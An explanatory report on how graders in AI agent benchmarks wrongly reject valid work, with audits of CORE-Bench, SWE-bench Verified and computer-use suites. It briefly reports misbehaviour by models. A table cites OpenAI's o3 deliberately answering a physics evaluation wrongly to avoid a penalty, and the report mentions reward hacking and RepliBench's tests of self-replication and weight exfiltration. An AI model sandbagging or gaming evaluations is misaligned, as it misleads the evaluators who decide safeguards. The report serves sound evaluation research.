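# When graders reject valid work: false negatives in autonomy and machine-learning research tasks for AI agents

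## Graders in agent tasks and the ways they can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands, edit files and keep working over many steps. Researchers test agents on long tasks, such as fixing a bug or training a model, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a test suite, a script, a second language model or a person. Sometimes it fails an attempt that met the task's requirements. METR, a non-profit that measures how much work AI agents can do on their own, found several tasks in its suite where the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grading code passed only attempts that exceeded it. This penalized models that followed the instructions, while models that ignored the stated target scored better, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude developer Anthropic.

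When a grader rejects valid work, the result is a false negative, which makes the agent look less capable than it is. Such errors can affect decisions about safeguards as well as leaderboard rankings. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that many leading developers have committed to using capability measurements to decide what safeguards a model needs.

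### From instructions to score

Kwa and colleagues describe a task in which the agent receives a Python program that tests trading rules on past data. The agent has to make the program run thirty times faster by writing custom GPU code, while keeping all of its functions. A skilled person needs about eight hours to do this.

The agent starts with the task text, a set of tools and any standing instructions that come with the model. The benchmark supplies some of these, the model's provider supplies others, and the rest come from the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) warns that it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw.

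The model then works in a loop. It writes some text, usually calls a tool, reads the result or error message, and repeats this for anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands. The loop ends when the agent declares itself finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or money. The same agent can succeed on one try and fail on the next, so METR starts six independent runs of each task, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

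The submission is what the agent leaves behind. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript, the full record of the run, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. If an agent says it has booked a flight, that message is part of the transcript, and the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the trading program, the outcome is the rewritten code on disk.

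For a task like this one, the grader would run the old and new programs on the same inputs, compare the results, and divide the old running time by the new one to get the speed-up. Kwa and colleagues then convert any continuous score into a pass or a fail, using a threshold chosen to represent human performance. With a threshold of 30, speed-ups of 29.8 and 2 would both score zero. If the code required a speed-up greater than 30, an agent that reached exactly 30 and stopped would also score zero.

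The grader may also never run. *AOS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents a stream of tasks in one shared container, reports "false zeros" on ten tasks. The graders needed pytest, a program that runs Python tests, but the container did not have it. A routine check missed the fault because some of the reference solutions (the stored solutions that prove a task can be done) installed pytest themselves. *AOS-Bench* dropped these tasks because the zeros didn't show whether the agent's work was good or bad.

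That episode shows that a passing reference solution proves only that the grader accepts one approach. Other valid approaches, or the same approach under real test conditions, may still fail. In some *AOS-Bench* workloads, for example, two tasks write to the same file, and grading happens only after the whole stream has ended, when the file holds just one task's output. Each task passes when an agent does it alone, but the pair never passed together in 75 trials across five systems.

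### The task suites and their graders

Seven suites come up repeatedly in the literature on rejected solutions.

METR uses HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) and RE-Bench to estimate an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the agent completes 50% of the time. Kwa and colleagues used 97 HCAST tasks, mostly in software, that take humans from one minute to 30 hours. They also used seven RE-Bench tasks, each an eight-hour problem in machine-learning research engineering. Scoring is automatic in both. To count as a success, an HCAST attempt has to reach the target score that human testers also aimed for, and a RE-Bench attempt has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

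*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model. The agent trains a model and submits a file of predictions. Grading code scores the file with the competition's own metric and compares the score with the human leaderboard. The main reported result is the share of attempts that would have won a medal.

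Two suites test agents on published research. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), agents must replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. A fresh machine runs the agent's script, and then an LLM judge (a language model) marks the result against a rubric, a tree of weighted pass-or-fail criteria. There are 8,316 criteria across the 20 papers. In *CORE-Bench*, agents are given a paper's code and must get it running and answer questions about the output. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) ran each paper's code three times by hand, and an attempt passes only if every answer falls inside a 95% prediction interval around those runs.

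SWE-bench Verified gives the agent a real issue from a popular Python project and grades the fix by running the project's tests. The fix must make the failing tests pass without breaking the others. SWE-bench Pro has longer problems of the same sort and also grades them with tests.

Only PaperBench in this group relies on a language model's judgment. The rest use code, which Anthropic's guide describes as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer departs from the expected pattern. Model graders handle varied answers better, but they can give different verdicts on the same work and need checking against human experts. Human graders are the standard against which both kinds are judged, but they are too slow for routine use. Starace and colleagues found that an expert can take tens of hours to grade a single replication attempt.

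### False negatives, false positives and the pass rate

A false negative is a valid attempt that the grader fails or scores too low, and a false positive is an invalid attempt that it passes or scores too high. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) is a suite in which agents carry out long chains of calls to web services. An independent red team attacked its finished grader and found six faults, two that rejected correct work and four that accepted incorrect work. The error cells below show one fault of each kind.

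| | Grader passes the attempt | Grader fails the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| **Attempt did what the task asked** | Correct pass | False negative: the amount is right, but it lacks a currency unit that the agent had no way to know |
| **Attempt did not do what the task asked** | False positive: the agent copies the graded value from nearby data and never fetches it | Correct failure |

Whether a grader has made an error depends on how the task defines success. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, count an answer in the wrong format as a true failure if the instructions specified the format, which seems right. Other cases are harder to classify. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on real software issues and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, yet when reviewers read a subset of its submissions,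 they found none that could be merged as it stood. The grader produced false positives if the task was to write a change that a maintainer would accept, but not if it was only to make the tests pass. In an example from Anthropic's guide, Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to sort out a flight booking and found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the answer key allowed, but the grader failed it. Whether that is a false negative depends on whether the task was defined by the letter of the policy or by its intention.

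Once someone has settled what counts as valid, the arithmetic is short. Let *p* be the true pass rate, the share of attempts that are valid. Let *r* be the false-negative rate, the share of valid attempts that the grader fails, and *q* the false-positive rate, the share of invalid attempts that it passes. Then

observed pass rate = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, 60 of them valid, and the grader rejects valid work at a rate *r* of 15% and accepts invalid work at a rate *q* of 5%. The grader passes 51 of the 60 valid attempts and 2 of the 40 invalid ones, so the observed pass rate is 53%, seven points too low. The two errors cancel when *pr* equals (1 − *p*)*q*, where *p* is the true pass rate. With these error rates, that happens when *p* is 25%. The observed pass rate is too high when *p* is below 25% and too low when *p* is above it, and the shortfall grows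 as the agent improves.

The false-negative rate, *r*, is easy to confuse with the share of failing grades that are wrong, which auditors often report. In the example, the grader failed 47 attempts, 9 of which were valid, so 19% of its failing grades are wrong although *r* is 15%. If the agent improves until 90 of its 100 attempts are valid, about 59% of the failing grades are wrong, so the grader appears to have got worse even though it hasn't changed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), an audit of five benchmarks for agents that operate browsers and desktops, found that 10.7% of the failing grades it checked were false negatives (95% confidence interval 6.7% to 16.6%). That figure is a share of failing grades, so it cannot be used as *r* in the formula, and it will not carry over to a stronger agent.

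Lowering one error rate tends to raise the other, because a stricter check catches more shortcuts but also rejects more unusual, valid work. Some graders are also deliberately made strict to lower pass rates. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a set of physics research tasks, calls this a major source of defects and notes that a human expert's correct solution may fail as a result. When METR (2026) revised its suite of 170 tasks, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 more, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or agents could easily reward-hack the task, meaning score well without doing the work. These reasons cover errors in both directions, so the count is better evidence of how much maintenance a careful suite needs than of the size of *r*.

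### Low scores with other causes

An agent can score below its ability even when the grader makes no mistake. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of agent logs, compared what they found with published evaluation reports, and sorted the causes of underestimation into four groups.

| Cause | What happens in the run | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | The model underperforms on purpose | OpenAI's o3 reasoned that too good a physics score would bring a penalty and that it should answer wrongly |
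| Environmental barriers | A missing or faulty tool stops the agent | Installing missing Python packages raised performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% |
| Refusals | The model declines, or quietly stops engaging | The UK AI Security Institute found that refusals had led it to underestimate models on a cybersecurity evaluation |
| Grading artifacts | The scoring itself goes wrong | A scoring bug in HCAST understated the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% |

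Kirgis and colleagues put weak scaffolds and tight token limits in a separate category, which covers whether a measured capability carries over to real use. Both effects can be large. They cite an analysis by the research group Epoch AI in which better scaffolds raised leading models' performance on SWE-bench by as much as 20%, and a cybersecurity study in which scores kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens used, up to 50 million. They acknowledge that the boundary between the categories depends on what a benchmark is supposed to measure. A token limit that cuts an agent off halfway distorts a measurement of its general capacity for cyberattacks, but is part of the set-up if the benchmark is supposed to measure a particular model with that scaffold and token limit.

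A more useful way to tell false negatives from other failures is to check whether valid work existed when the run ended. There usually isn't any after a refusal, a deliberate wrong answer, a missing tool or an exhausted budget. In those cases the grader is right to reject the submission, and the mistake is to infer from it that the agent lacks the ability. Re-grading the saved files will correct a false negative, but a refusal needs a new run.

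By this test, "grading artifacts" is a slightly wider class than false negatives. Kirgis and colleagues include a case in which the benchmark's instructions required the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's required it to return as much context as possible. No answer could satisfy both, so this is better described as a broken task, one that no agent can fairly pass as written. The audit of computer-use benchmarks counts broken tasks separately, at 4.7% of the failures it checked. Many were open-web tasks where search engines no longer worked or a CAPTCHA blocked the agent. A score increase can also have several causes. When Claude Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench, the changes included corrected grading and a less restrictive scaffold, so false negatives cannot account for the whole gain.

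### Underspecified tasks and over-strict graders

Terminal-Bench, a suite of technical tasks that agents carry out at the command line, had a task that asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests looked for the script at only one path. The task can be called underspecified or the grader too strict, since changing either would fix the mismatch. The instructions could name the path, or the tests could find the script wherever it is. METR's threshold tasks have the same kind of mismatch. The instructions could have asked for a score above the target, or the code could have accepted a score equal to it.

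A hidden requirement is one that the grader enforces but that the agent was not told and could not reasonably infer. Auditors can classify it as a flaw in the task or in the grader, and the choice is partly arbitrary. Zhu and colleagues separate task validity (an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability in question) from outcome validity (a pass means that the agent solved the task). Their checklist puts stating the required answer format in the task description under outcome validity, even though the fix is to change the task. Kirgis and colleagues found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks in the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. They classified nine as conflicts with the written policy, eight as ambiguous instructions and eight as database or grading errors. Another auditor could agree on all the facts and still classify several of these differently, so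 a low count of grader errors may only mean that the auditor attributed the flaws to the instructions.

Some defects lie entirely in the grader. The second false negative in *APIFlow-Bench* came from a check on a call that creates a record. A correct call returns status code 201, but the check accepted only 200, so it would have rejected a correct call however the task was worded.

Not every unstated criterion is a hidden requirement. Starace and colleagues keep PaperBench's rubric from the agent so that it cannot tailor its work to the rubric, and they expect it to infer from the paper what it has to replicate. They add clarifications from the paper's authors on points the text leaves open. A criterion is then fair if a competent reader would have inferred it. Anthropic's guide offers a workable standard for this: two experts in the field, judging independently, should reach the same verdict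 on an attempt, and should be able to pass the task themselves.

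## Comparing an answer or a final state with a stored expectation

Many graders compare the agent's work with an expectation stored in advance. The expectation may be a word, a number, or a description of how certain files and database records should look when the agent finishes. The task's author usually gets it by doing the task once or a few times and recording the result. Such a grader rejects valid work whenever a correct attempt ends in a result the author did not record.

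### Text answers

To check for an exact string match, the grader reads the agent's answer from the required location and tidies it, for example by removing spaces at either end and changing capitals to lower case. It then compares the result with the stored answer character by character. A single difference means a fail, so valid answers fail when the tidying leaves in a difference that a human reader would ignore.

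CORE-Bench has agents rerun the code of published papers and write their answers to a file called report.json, where each question serves as the label, or key, for its answer. Siegel and colleagues found that early agents often failed to create the file or left out the correct keys. Those were true failures, since the format was part of the task. But a key can be a long sentence, and if an agent miscopies one character of it, the grader may not find a correct answer. The original code did not normalize the keys before grading, but the version in Inspect Evals, a public collection of re-implemented benchmarks, does.

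An answer can also differ from the stored one and still be correct. The CORE-Bench team later reviewed CORE-Bench Hard, the 45 test tasks in which the agent gets only the code, the data and a README file. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list the corrections they made to the grading of those tasks and of a companion suite from other fields. The table shows six of them.

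| The question asked for | The grader expected | It now also accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A true-or-false result | The text "True" or "False" | The same value as a Boolean, the data type programs use for true and false |
| The top-ranked university | An abbreviation | The full name |
| The group with the highest median score | One name | A second name, because the figure and the data label the group differently |
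| The color of the line with the highest activation | The color in one plot | The color in a second plot of the same quantity |
| The cell types with the highest correlation, as a list | One list in one order | Any order, and the cell types from a second plot |
| The p-value of a statistical test | One value | Two other values that the same code produces on every run |

Converting a Boolean to text does not make any wrong answer right, and neither does ignoring the order of a list when order has no meaning. The p-value question did not specify which of three values to report, so the fair options were to rewrite it or to accept all three. But accepting all three gives an agent that picks a value carelessly a better chance of passing. The tasks with two plots involve the same trade-off.

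### Numbers and the width of an interval

When the stored value is a number, the grader converts the answer to a number and passes it if it falls within a range around that value. The range can come from a fixed number of decimal places, a fixed percentage, or the spread of repeated runs.

CORE-Bench uses repeated runs, because some research code gives slightly different results each time. The 95% prediction interval around its three manual runs is a range that should contain the result of one further run 95% of the time. Siegel and colleagues describe the interval in words. Nadgir and colleagues print code for one in the instructions for a later study in which people and agents reproduced papers. It computes the standard formula:

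interval = *m* ± *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*n*)

*n* is the number of runs, *m* is their mean and *s* is their standard deviation, calculated with *n* − 1 in the denominator. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the scatter of the new run and the 1/*n* for the uncertainty about the mean. The multiplier *t* comes from Student's t-distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. It makes the interval wider when *s* is estimated from only a few runs.

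With three runs, *t* is 4.303 and the square root is 1.155, so the interval is the mean plus or minus 4.97 standard deviations. Suppose three runs give a model accuracy of 81.2%, 81.6% and 82.0%. The mean is 81.6 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the grader accepts anything from about 79.6 to 83.6. This range is wide enough that an agent that reports 81 after rounding will pass.

Suppose the code is deterministic and all three runs give 96.124991. The standard deviation is zero, so the interval is a single point, and an answer of 96.12 fails. Anthropic's guide to evaluations describes a nearly identical case, in which the CORE-Bench grader penalized "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". Even an agent that copies every digit can fail, because computers store most decimal fractions inexactly. In double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so two correct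 programs that add the same numbers in a different order can disagree in the last digit.

CORE-Bench grades the most reproducible results most strictly, because the interval has no width when every run gives the same answer. Only 17 of its 181 questions have answers that vary from run to run, according to Siegel and colleagues, who made such questions rarer by keeping only papers whose results had low variance. One program they rejected gave a probability of 0.423 on one run and 0.783 on the next. If a third run had given a value halfway between, the interval would have extended from about −0.29 to 1.50, and the grader would have accepted every possible probability. Screening out such papers prevents false positives of this kind, but it leaves a benchmark made up mostly of results that get the strictest grading.

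An obvious repair is to add a small fixed tolerance. In CORE-Bench v1.1, the corrected version of CORE-Bench Hard, Nadgir and colleagues widened each end of the interval by the default tolerance of a comparison function in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. That tolerance is a relative difference of one part in 100,000 plus a tiny absolute amount, or roughly 0.001 around 96.124991. This is enough to accept differences in the last stored digit, but not to accept 96.12, which is off by 0.005.

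Graders therefore need a separate rule for rounding. Nadgir and colleagues added one for agents that report the full value when the stored answer is rounded. In one task, the code writes the full accuracy to a text file and rounds it in a figure. The stored answer came from the figure, but the agent read the text file. Grading a rounded answer is harder when the stored answer is unrounded. If the question does not specify a precision, two decimal places seem reasonable, and a grader that requires six is applying a hidden rule. But an agent that rounds has made a mistake when the instructions ask for the exact value, as they did in the later reproduction study.

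### Variation that three runs do not show

Three runs can also be too few to reveal randomness. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent had to name the highest line at a certain point on a plot. Three runs during construction gave the same answer, so the question looked deterministic. Nadgir and colleagues later noticed that several agents had failed it with no visible mistake, ran the script twice more, and found that the answer changed. If a program gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B otherwise, three runs will agree about 52% of the time. When they agree on A, the grader will reject one correct attempt in five.

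Repeated runs in one software environment also don't capture the variation between environments. In CORE-Bench Hard the agent has to build its own environment, and one task asked for a true positive rate that came out differently under Python 3.12 with recent libraries than under the Python 3.6 of the original runs. An agent that reports the Python 3.12 value has done what the task asked. In another task the script sets its random seed, which fixes the sequence of random draws, on its first lines, so an agent that runs only the relevant calculation gets different draws. That agent has arguably skipped part of the task, since the point was to reproduce the result by running the paper's code.

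Even when results vary as the formula assumes, a 95% interval rejects 5% of correct runs. This matters little for CORE-Bench, because only 17 of the 181 questions have variable answers, and a faultless agent would lose about one of them. It would matter a lot in a suite where most results are random and an attempt has to get everything right. CORE-Bench has between one and eight questions for each paper, and one miss fails the task. If the grader wrongly rejects each correct answer with probability *e*, independently of the others, it rejects a fully correct attempt at a task with *k* questions with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*. With *e* at 5%, that is about 10% for two questions and 34% for eight.

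### The re-grading of CORE-Bench

The best-documented correction of such a grader came in December 2025, after a separate change in the agent's scaffold. The Princeton team behind CORE-Bench had just published a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 in its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming work. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reports that the model scored 78% in Claude Code under the original grading.

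The first jump came from the change of scaffold, not from grading. The benchmark's public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists the two scores as 42.22% and 77.78%, or 19 and 35 of 45 tasks, a net gain of 16. Kapoor was unsure why the gain was so large. Claude Opus 4.1 had scored almost ten percentage points higher in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code, so Claude Code was not the better scaffold for every model.

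Carlini had also found that the grader was rejecting correct answers. The team checked the rejected work by hand and re-graded eight tasks as correct. In some, the interval had narrowed to a single value, and the grader had rejected answers over tiny numerical differences. In others, the question allowed more than one reading, and the agent had chosen a valid one that the stored answer did not match. The team also removed one task because the paper's code downloads a dataset from an address that no longer works. After these changes the score was 95%, with two failures left. According to Kapoor, the agent had failed in those tasks to resolve conflicts between software packages and to identify the relevant results.

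The published counts don't add up. Thirty-five passes plus eight re-graded tasks make 43. With one of the 45 tasks removed, that would be 43 out of 44, or 97.7%, with one failure. The leaderboard lists 95.5%, which matches 42 out of 44 and the two failures Kapoor reports. The counts would agree if the agent had originally passed the removed task, since 34 plus 8 is 42. An agent could have passed a task with a dead download link if the answer was already in a saved file, and Nadgir and colleagues found tasks with that weakness. Neither Kapoor's account nor the leaderboard confirms this explanation. The discrepancy is one task and doesn't affect the conclusion.

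Eight of the agent's ten failing grades (80%) were false negatives. The false-negative rate was much lower, at 8 out of 42 valid attempts, or 19%, if every remaining pass was valid. The two figures differ so much because an agent this strong has few true failures.

The 95% also needs to be read with some care, because the team re-examined only the failures, and a check of that kind can only raise a score. When Nadgir and colleagues later examined the tasks for errors in both directions, they found 15 with outright errors and 20 where an agent could get the answer from an existing file with little or no reproduction. Four tasks had both problems. They sorted the 15 tasks with outright errors as follows.

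| Error | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The grader missed a rounding difference, a last-digit difference or another valid answer | 7 |
| The task depended on missing data or software, or had no stable result | 4 |
| The question was unclear or mistaken | 3 |
| The stored answer was wrong | 1 |

The question with the wrong stored answer asked for the highest value on an axis, but the stored answer was the lowest. Such a grader produces false positives as well as false negatives, because it passes agents that mistake the lowest value for the highest and fails those that read the plot correctly.

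The leaderboard shows a manually validated score only for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The next entry, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same scaffold, has 62.2% from the automatic grader alone. The fair comparison is between the two automatic scores, 78% and 62%, because nobody knows how many of Sonnet 4.5's 17 failures were also valid work that the grader rejected. The 42% score for CORE-Agent was not manually validated either, so the scaffold's share of the total gain is also measured with a faulty grader.

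Corrections on this scale still leave some borderline cases. Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures in 390 runs on the corrected benchmark. Two were due to precision or rounding and one to a format mismatch. They count these three as failures of the agent, which may well be right, but a second reader should check these first.

### Checking the final state

When a task asks the agent to change something, there may be no answer to compare. An end-state check instead inspects the files, services or databases after the agent has stopped. It usually has three steps. A small program fetches the relevant part of the final state, such as a file, a setting, a database record or the address of an open web page. A second program compares it with the stored expectation. The grader then combines the results, normally requiring every comparison to succeed.

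Anthropic's guide gives two examples of benchmarks for agents that operate a computer through its screen. WebArena, a suite of tasks on copies of websites, checks URLs and page contents. For tasks that change data, it also checks the underlying state, such as whether an order exists in the database. OSWorld gives the agent a full desktop and inspects files, application settings, database contents and the properties of items on the screen.

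Checking the final state rather than the agent's steps allows for valid routes that the task's author did not foresee. Agents regularly find such routes, so Anthropic advises against requiring a particular sequence of tool calls. But different routes often produce different final states. Suppose an agent has to make a document's headings bold, and the check looks for a bold mark on each heading. An agent that changes the heading style instead produces an identical page, and arguably a better document, but fails the check because the individual headings have no bold marks. A file's location can cause the same problem, as it did in Terminal-Bench.

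Designers have to judge how much of the state to compare. A check that compares a whole database with a saved copy will reject a correct attempt that also left a harmless log entry, while one that reads only a single field will miss an agent that set the field correctly but deleted the neighboring record. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* proposes that a check should test exactly what the task statement declares, and that its designers should try it on both valid alternatives and invalid attempts before release. This seems right as a general rule, but it requires a task statement complete enough to determine what the check should test.

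### An audit of 150 failing grades

That paper, published in July 2026, also measured how often such checks fail. It used 158 published runs from five benchmarks, all scored zero, and ran no new agents. Eight runs served to develop the labeling rules, and the other 150 formed the analyzed sample: 57 from OSWorld, 24 from WorkArena (office tasks in business software), and 23 each from WebArena, VisualWebArena (its picture-based relative) and AssistantBench (questions about the open web). Each run included the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots.

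Two language models from different companies, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently labeled every run as a real failure by the agent, valid work rejected by the grader, a broken task, or a case with unclear evidence. They also labeled the cause of each real failure. Two groups of people then labeled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were all 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the label or the cause, plus 30 on which they had agreed. When the two groups agreed, their label was final, and a majority vote decided the rest. The other 46 runs kept the label the models had agreed on.

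By this method, 23 of the 150 failing grades were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Sixteen (10.7% of the 150) were false negatives, and seven came from broken tasks.

| Benchmark | What its grader compares | Failing grades checked | False negatives | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine and its applications | 57 | 8 (14.0%) | 2 |
| WebArena | Text answers, addresses and page state | 23 | 5 (21.7%) | 0 |
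| VisualWebArena | The same, with visual checks | 23 | 3 (13.0%) | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in the business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | An open-web answer against a reference answer | 23 | 0 | 5 |

All five WebArena cases came from string matching. In one, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, out of the top ten posts in a books forum, and the grader failed it. The eight OSWorld cases were valid solutions that the state checks rejected because the agent had used a different method from the expected one. OSWorld also had a task that asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery data. The audit counts that task as broken, since there was no correct answer for the grader to reject.

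The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks by these figures. Applying the Wilson formula, which the audit used for its overall interval, to each row gives a range of about 10% to 42% for WebArena's rate of false negatives among failing grades, and about 7% to 25% for OSWorld's. For WorkArena, which had zero out of 24, the range is 0% to about 14%. WorkArena's true rate may still be lower than the others, because when a task consists of filling in particular fields of a record, there are few correct final states, and the task's author has a good chance of having stored the right one.

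The judgments varied more between labelers than a single percentage suggests. On the 104 runs that all four labelers saw, Claude called 7.7% of the failing grades wrong, GPT-5.5 called 13.5% wrong, and the two human groups called 20.2% and 13.5% wrong, counting false negatives and broken tasks together. These runs were harder than average because they included every disagreement between the models, but the highest rate was still more than two and a half times the lowest.

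When the team removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false negatives in the whole sample instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. An audit based only on text logs may therefore miss around 40% of the cases that the same labeler would find with screenshots, at least for agents that work through a screen. This audit sampled no passing grades, so it cannot show whether these benchmarks understate or overstate ability on balance.

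### Replication tasks and their parts

Some of the abilities that most worry safety researchers are too broad for a single check. One is autonomous replication, in which an AI agent would copy itself to new computers and keep running there without human help. Researchers also don't want to test this ability by letting it happen, so RepliBench, a suite the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides it into four areas: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of a protected system, setting up a working copy elsewhere, and persisting there over time.

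Dividing an ability this way turns a vague question into several that a grader can answer from a final state. A grader can compare a copied file with the original, send a request to a service and see whether it replies, or read the balance of a simulated account. Each check can go wrong in the ways already described. For example, the file may be complete but stored in a different format, or the service may work at an address the check does not try. Persistence is harder to grade from one final state, because a service running during the check may have been down an hour earlier, or the check may happen to run while a working service is restarting.

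The effect of a faulty check also depends on how the grader combines scores. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, so that an agent that completes most of the task scores better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit also limits the damage from a faulty check. Suppose a task has four parts and each check wrongly rejects valid work 10% of the time, independently of the others. An agent that completes all four parts will fail an all-or-nothing grade 34% of the time, but with equal credit for each part, its average score is still 90%. However, an agent can also average 75% by reliably completing three parts and never completing the fourth, which may be the most important part of a replication task.

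Manual scoring can resolve cases that a script cannot, such as whether a plausible plan would have worked had the simulation allowed it to continue. But human graders can disagree, as the computer-use audit found, and they need a full record of the run because the final state may not contain the evidence. A practical compromise is to let a script pass the clear successes and have a person read the failures, which is roughly what the CORE-Bench team ended up doing. For replication tasks, the failures most worth reading are those on a step that no agent has yet passed. If evaluators conclude that a model cannot replicate because it always fails one necessary step, that conclusion depends on the check for that step. If the check rejects a valid alternative, the conclusion can be wrong even when every other step is graded correctly.

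## Software tests that accept only one implementation

Graders for software tasks usually run the agent's code instead of comparing it with a stored answer, so in principle they can accept different programs that behave the same way. But the tests in the SWE-bench family come from the programmers who wrote one particular fix, and these tests often check details of that fix that the agent had no way to know.

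### How a past fix becomes a task

On GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code, a user reports a problem by opening an issue. A programmer responds with a pull request, a proposed change that usually contains both the fix and new or edited tests. SWE-bench turns this history into a task by taking the code from before the fix and using the issue text as the prompt. The fix becomes the reference solution, called the gold patch, and the tests become the hidden grader.

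According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an agent's patch has to pass every test, both those for the fix and those that check existing behavior, so a patch that fails one test scores the same as an empty patch. The Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (2026) reports that even the human fixes for SWE-bench Verified, known as gold patches, do not always pass. In ten runs of all 500, 491 passed every time and seven never did.

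The bigger problem is that developers wrote the tests only to confirm that their own change worked. They could call a new function by name because they had just written it, but the person who reported the issue wrote before the fix existed, often with no idea what it would look like. This causes no trouble in ordinary development, where the same programmer usually writes the fix and the tests and can ask the reporter about anything unclear, but the agent gets only the original report.

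### Details that the prompt leaves open

One task in SWE-bench Verified comes from pylint, which checks Python code and can draw diagrams of it. A user filed an issue asking for the diagrams to show type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who added this put part of the logic in a new function called get_annotation, and the hidden test file imports that function. The name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent that calls its function something else can produce the right diagrams and still fail, because Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file.

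OpenAI calls tests narrow when they enforce one way of writing the fix, and wide when they check for functionality that the prompt leaves out. Its example of wide tests comes from a task in sympy, a Python library for algebra. The original pull request fixed three issues with a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic, but the prompt describes only the third, a missing root at zero. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

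*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes further cases, including the three below. The first two come from Django, a framework for building websites.

| What the issue asks for | What the hidden test requires | A valid fix that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A date field should not crash when someone enters an enormous year | The field returns exactly "0-0-0" | Return the values as entered, which the field already does for other invalid dates |
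| A username box should show its maximum length in the page's HTML again | The program stores the length as the number 255 | Store it as the text "255", which produces identical HTML |
| Pylint should follow a standard for where programs keep their data, and the issue names the folder | Pylint uses the standard cache folder instead | Use the folder named in the issue |

None of the 30 best public submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard passed the third task. Aggarwal and Hu loosened the test to accept other sensible folders, and all 30 then passed.

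### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI knew about overly strict tests when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. It had expert engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three reviewing each problem, and kept 500 that seemed fair. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

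OpenAI reviewed the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any that a reviewer had flagged. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. It published only percentages, but they match the whole numbers of tasks in this table.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Tasks | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
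| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

In its summary, OpenAI attributes the whole 59.4% to tests that reject correct work, but its detailed account also includes faults in the problem descriptions. Narrow and wide tests account for 54.3 of the 59.4 percentage points.

If the reviewers were right, at least 16.4% of the suite is flawed. The true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. Applying the 59.4% rate to all 500 would give 297 flawed problems, which is almost certainly far too many. OpenAI chose the 138 because a strong model repeatedly failed them, and tests that reject valid work are one cause of such failures.

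Aggarwal and Hu's results show how strong this selection effect is. They had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the prompt and tests for all 500 tasks and judge whether some reasonable, correct fix would fail the tests. They counted a task as overspecified only if both models flagged it. Both models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions had solved. They flagged 117 of the 500 tasks (23%) overall.

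That 23% is a better estimate for the suite than any figure derived from the 138 problems. Aggarwal and Hu tested the method on tasks already classed as flawed or sound, based on human annotations or the records of earlier agents. The pair of models caught 89% of the flawed tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Correcting the 23% for both error rates lowers it by about one percentage point. The test tasks were clear cases, so the method may do worse on borderline ones.

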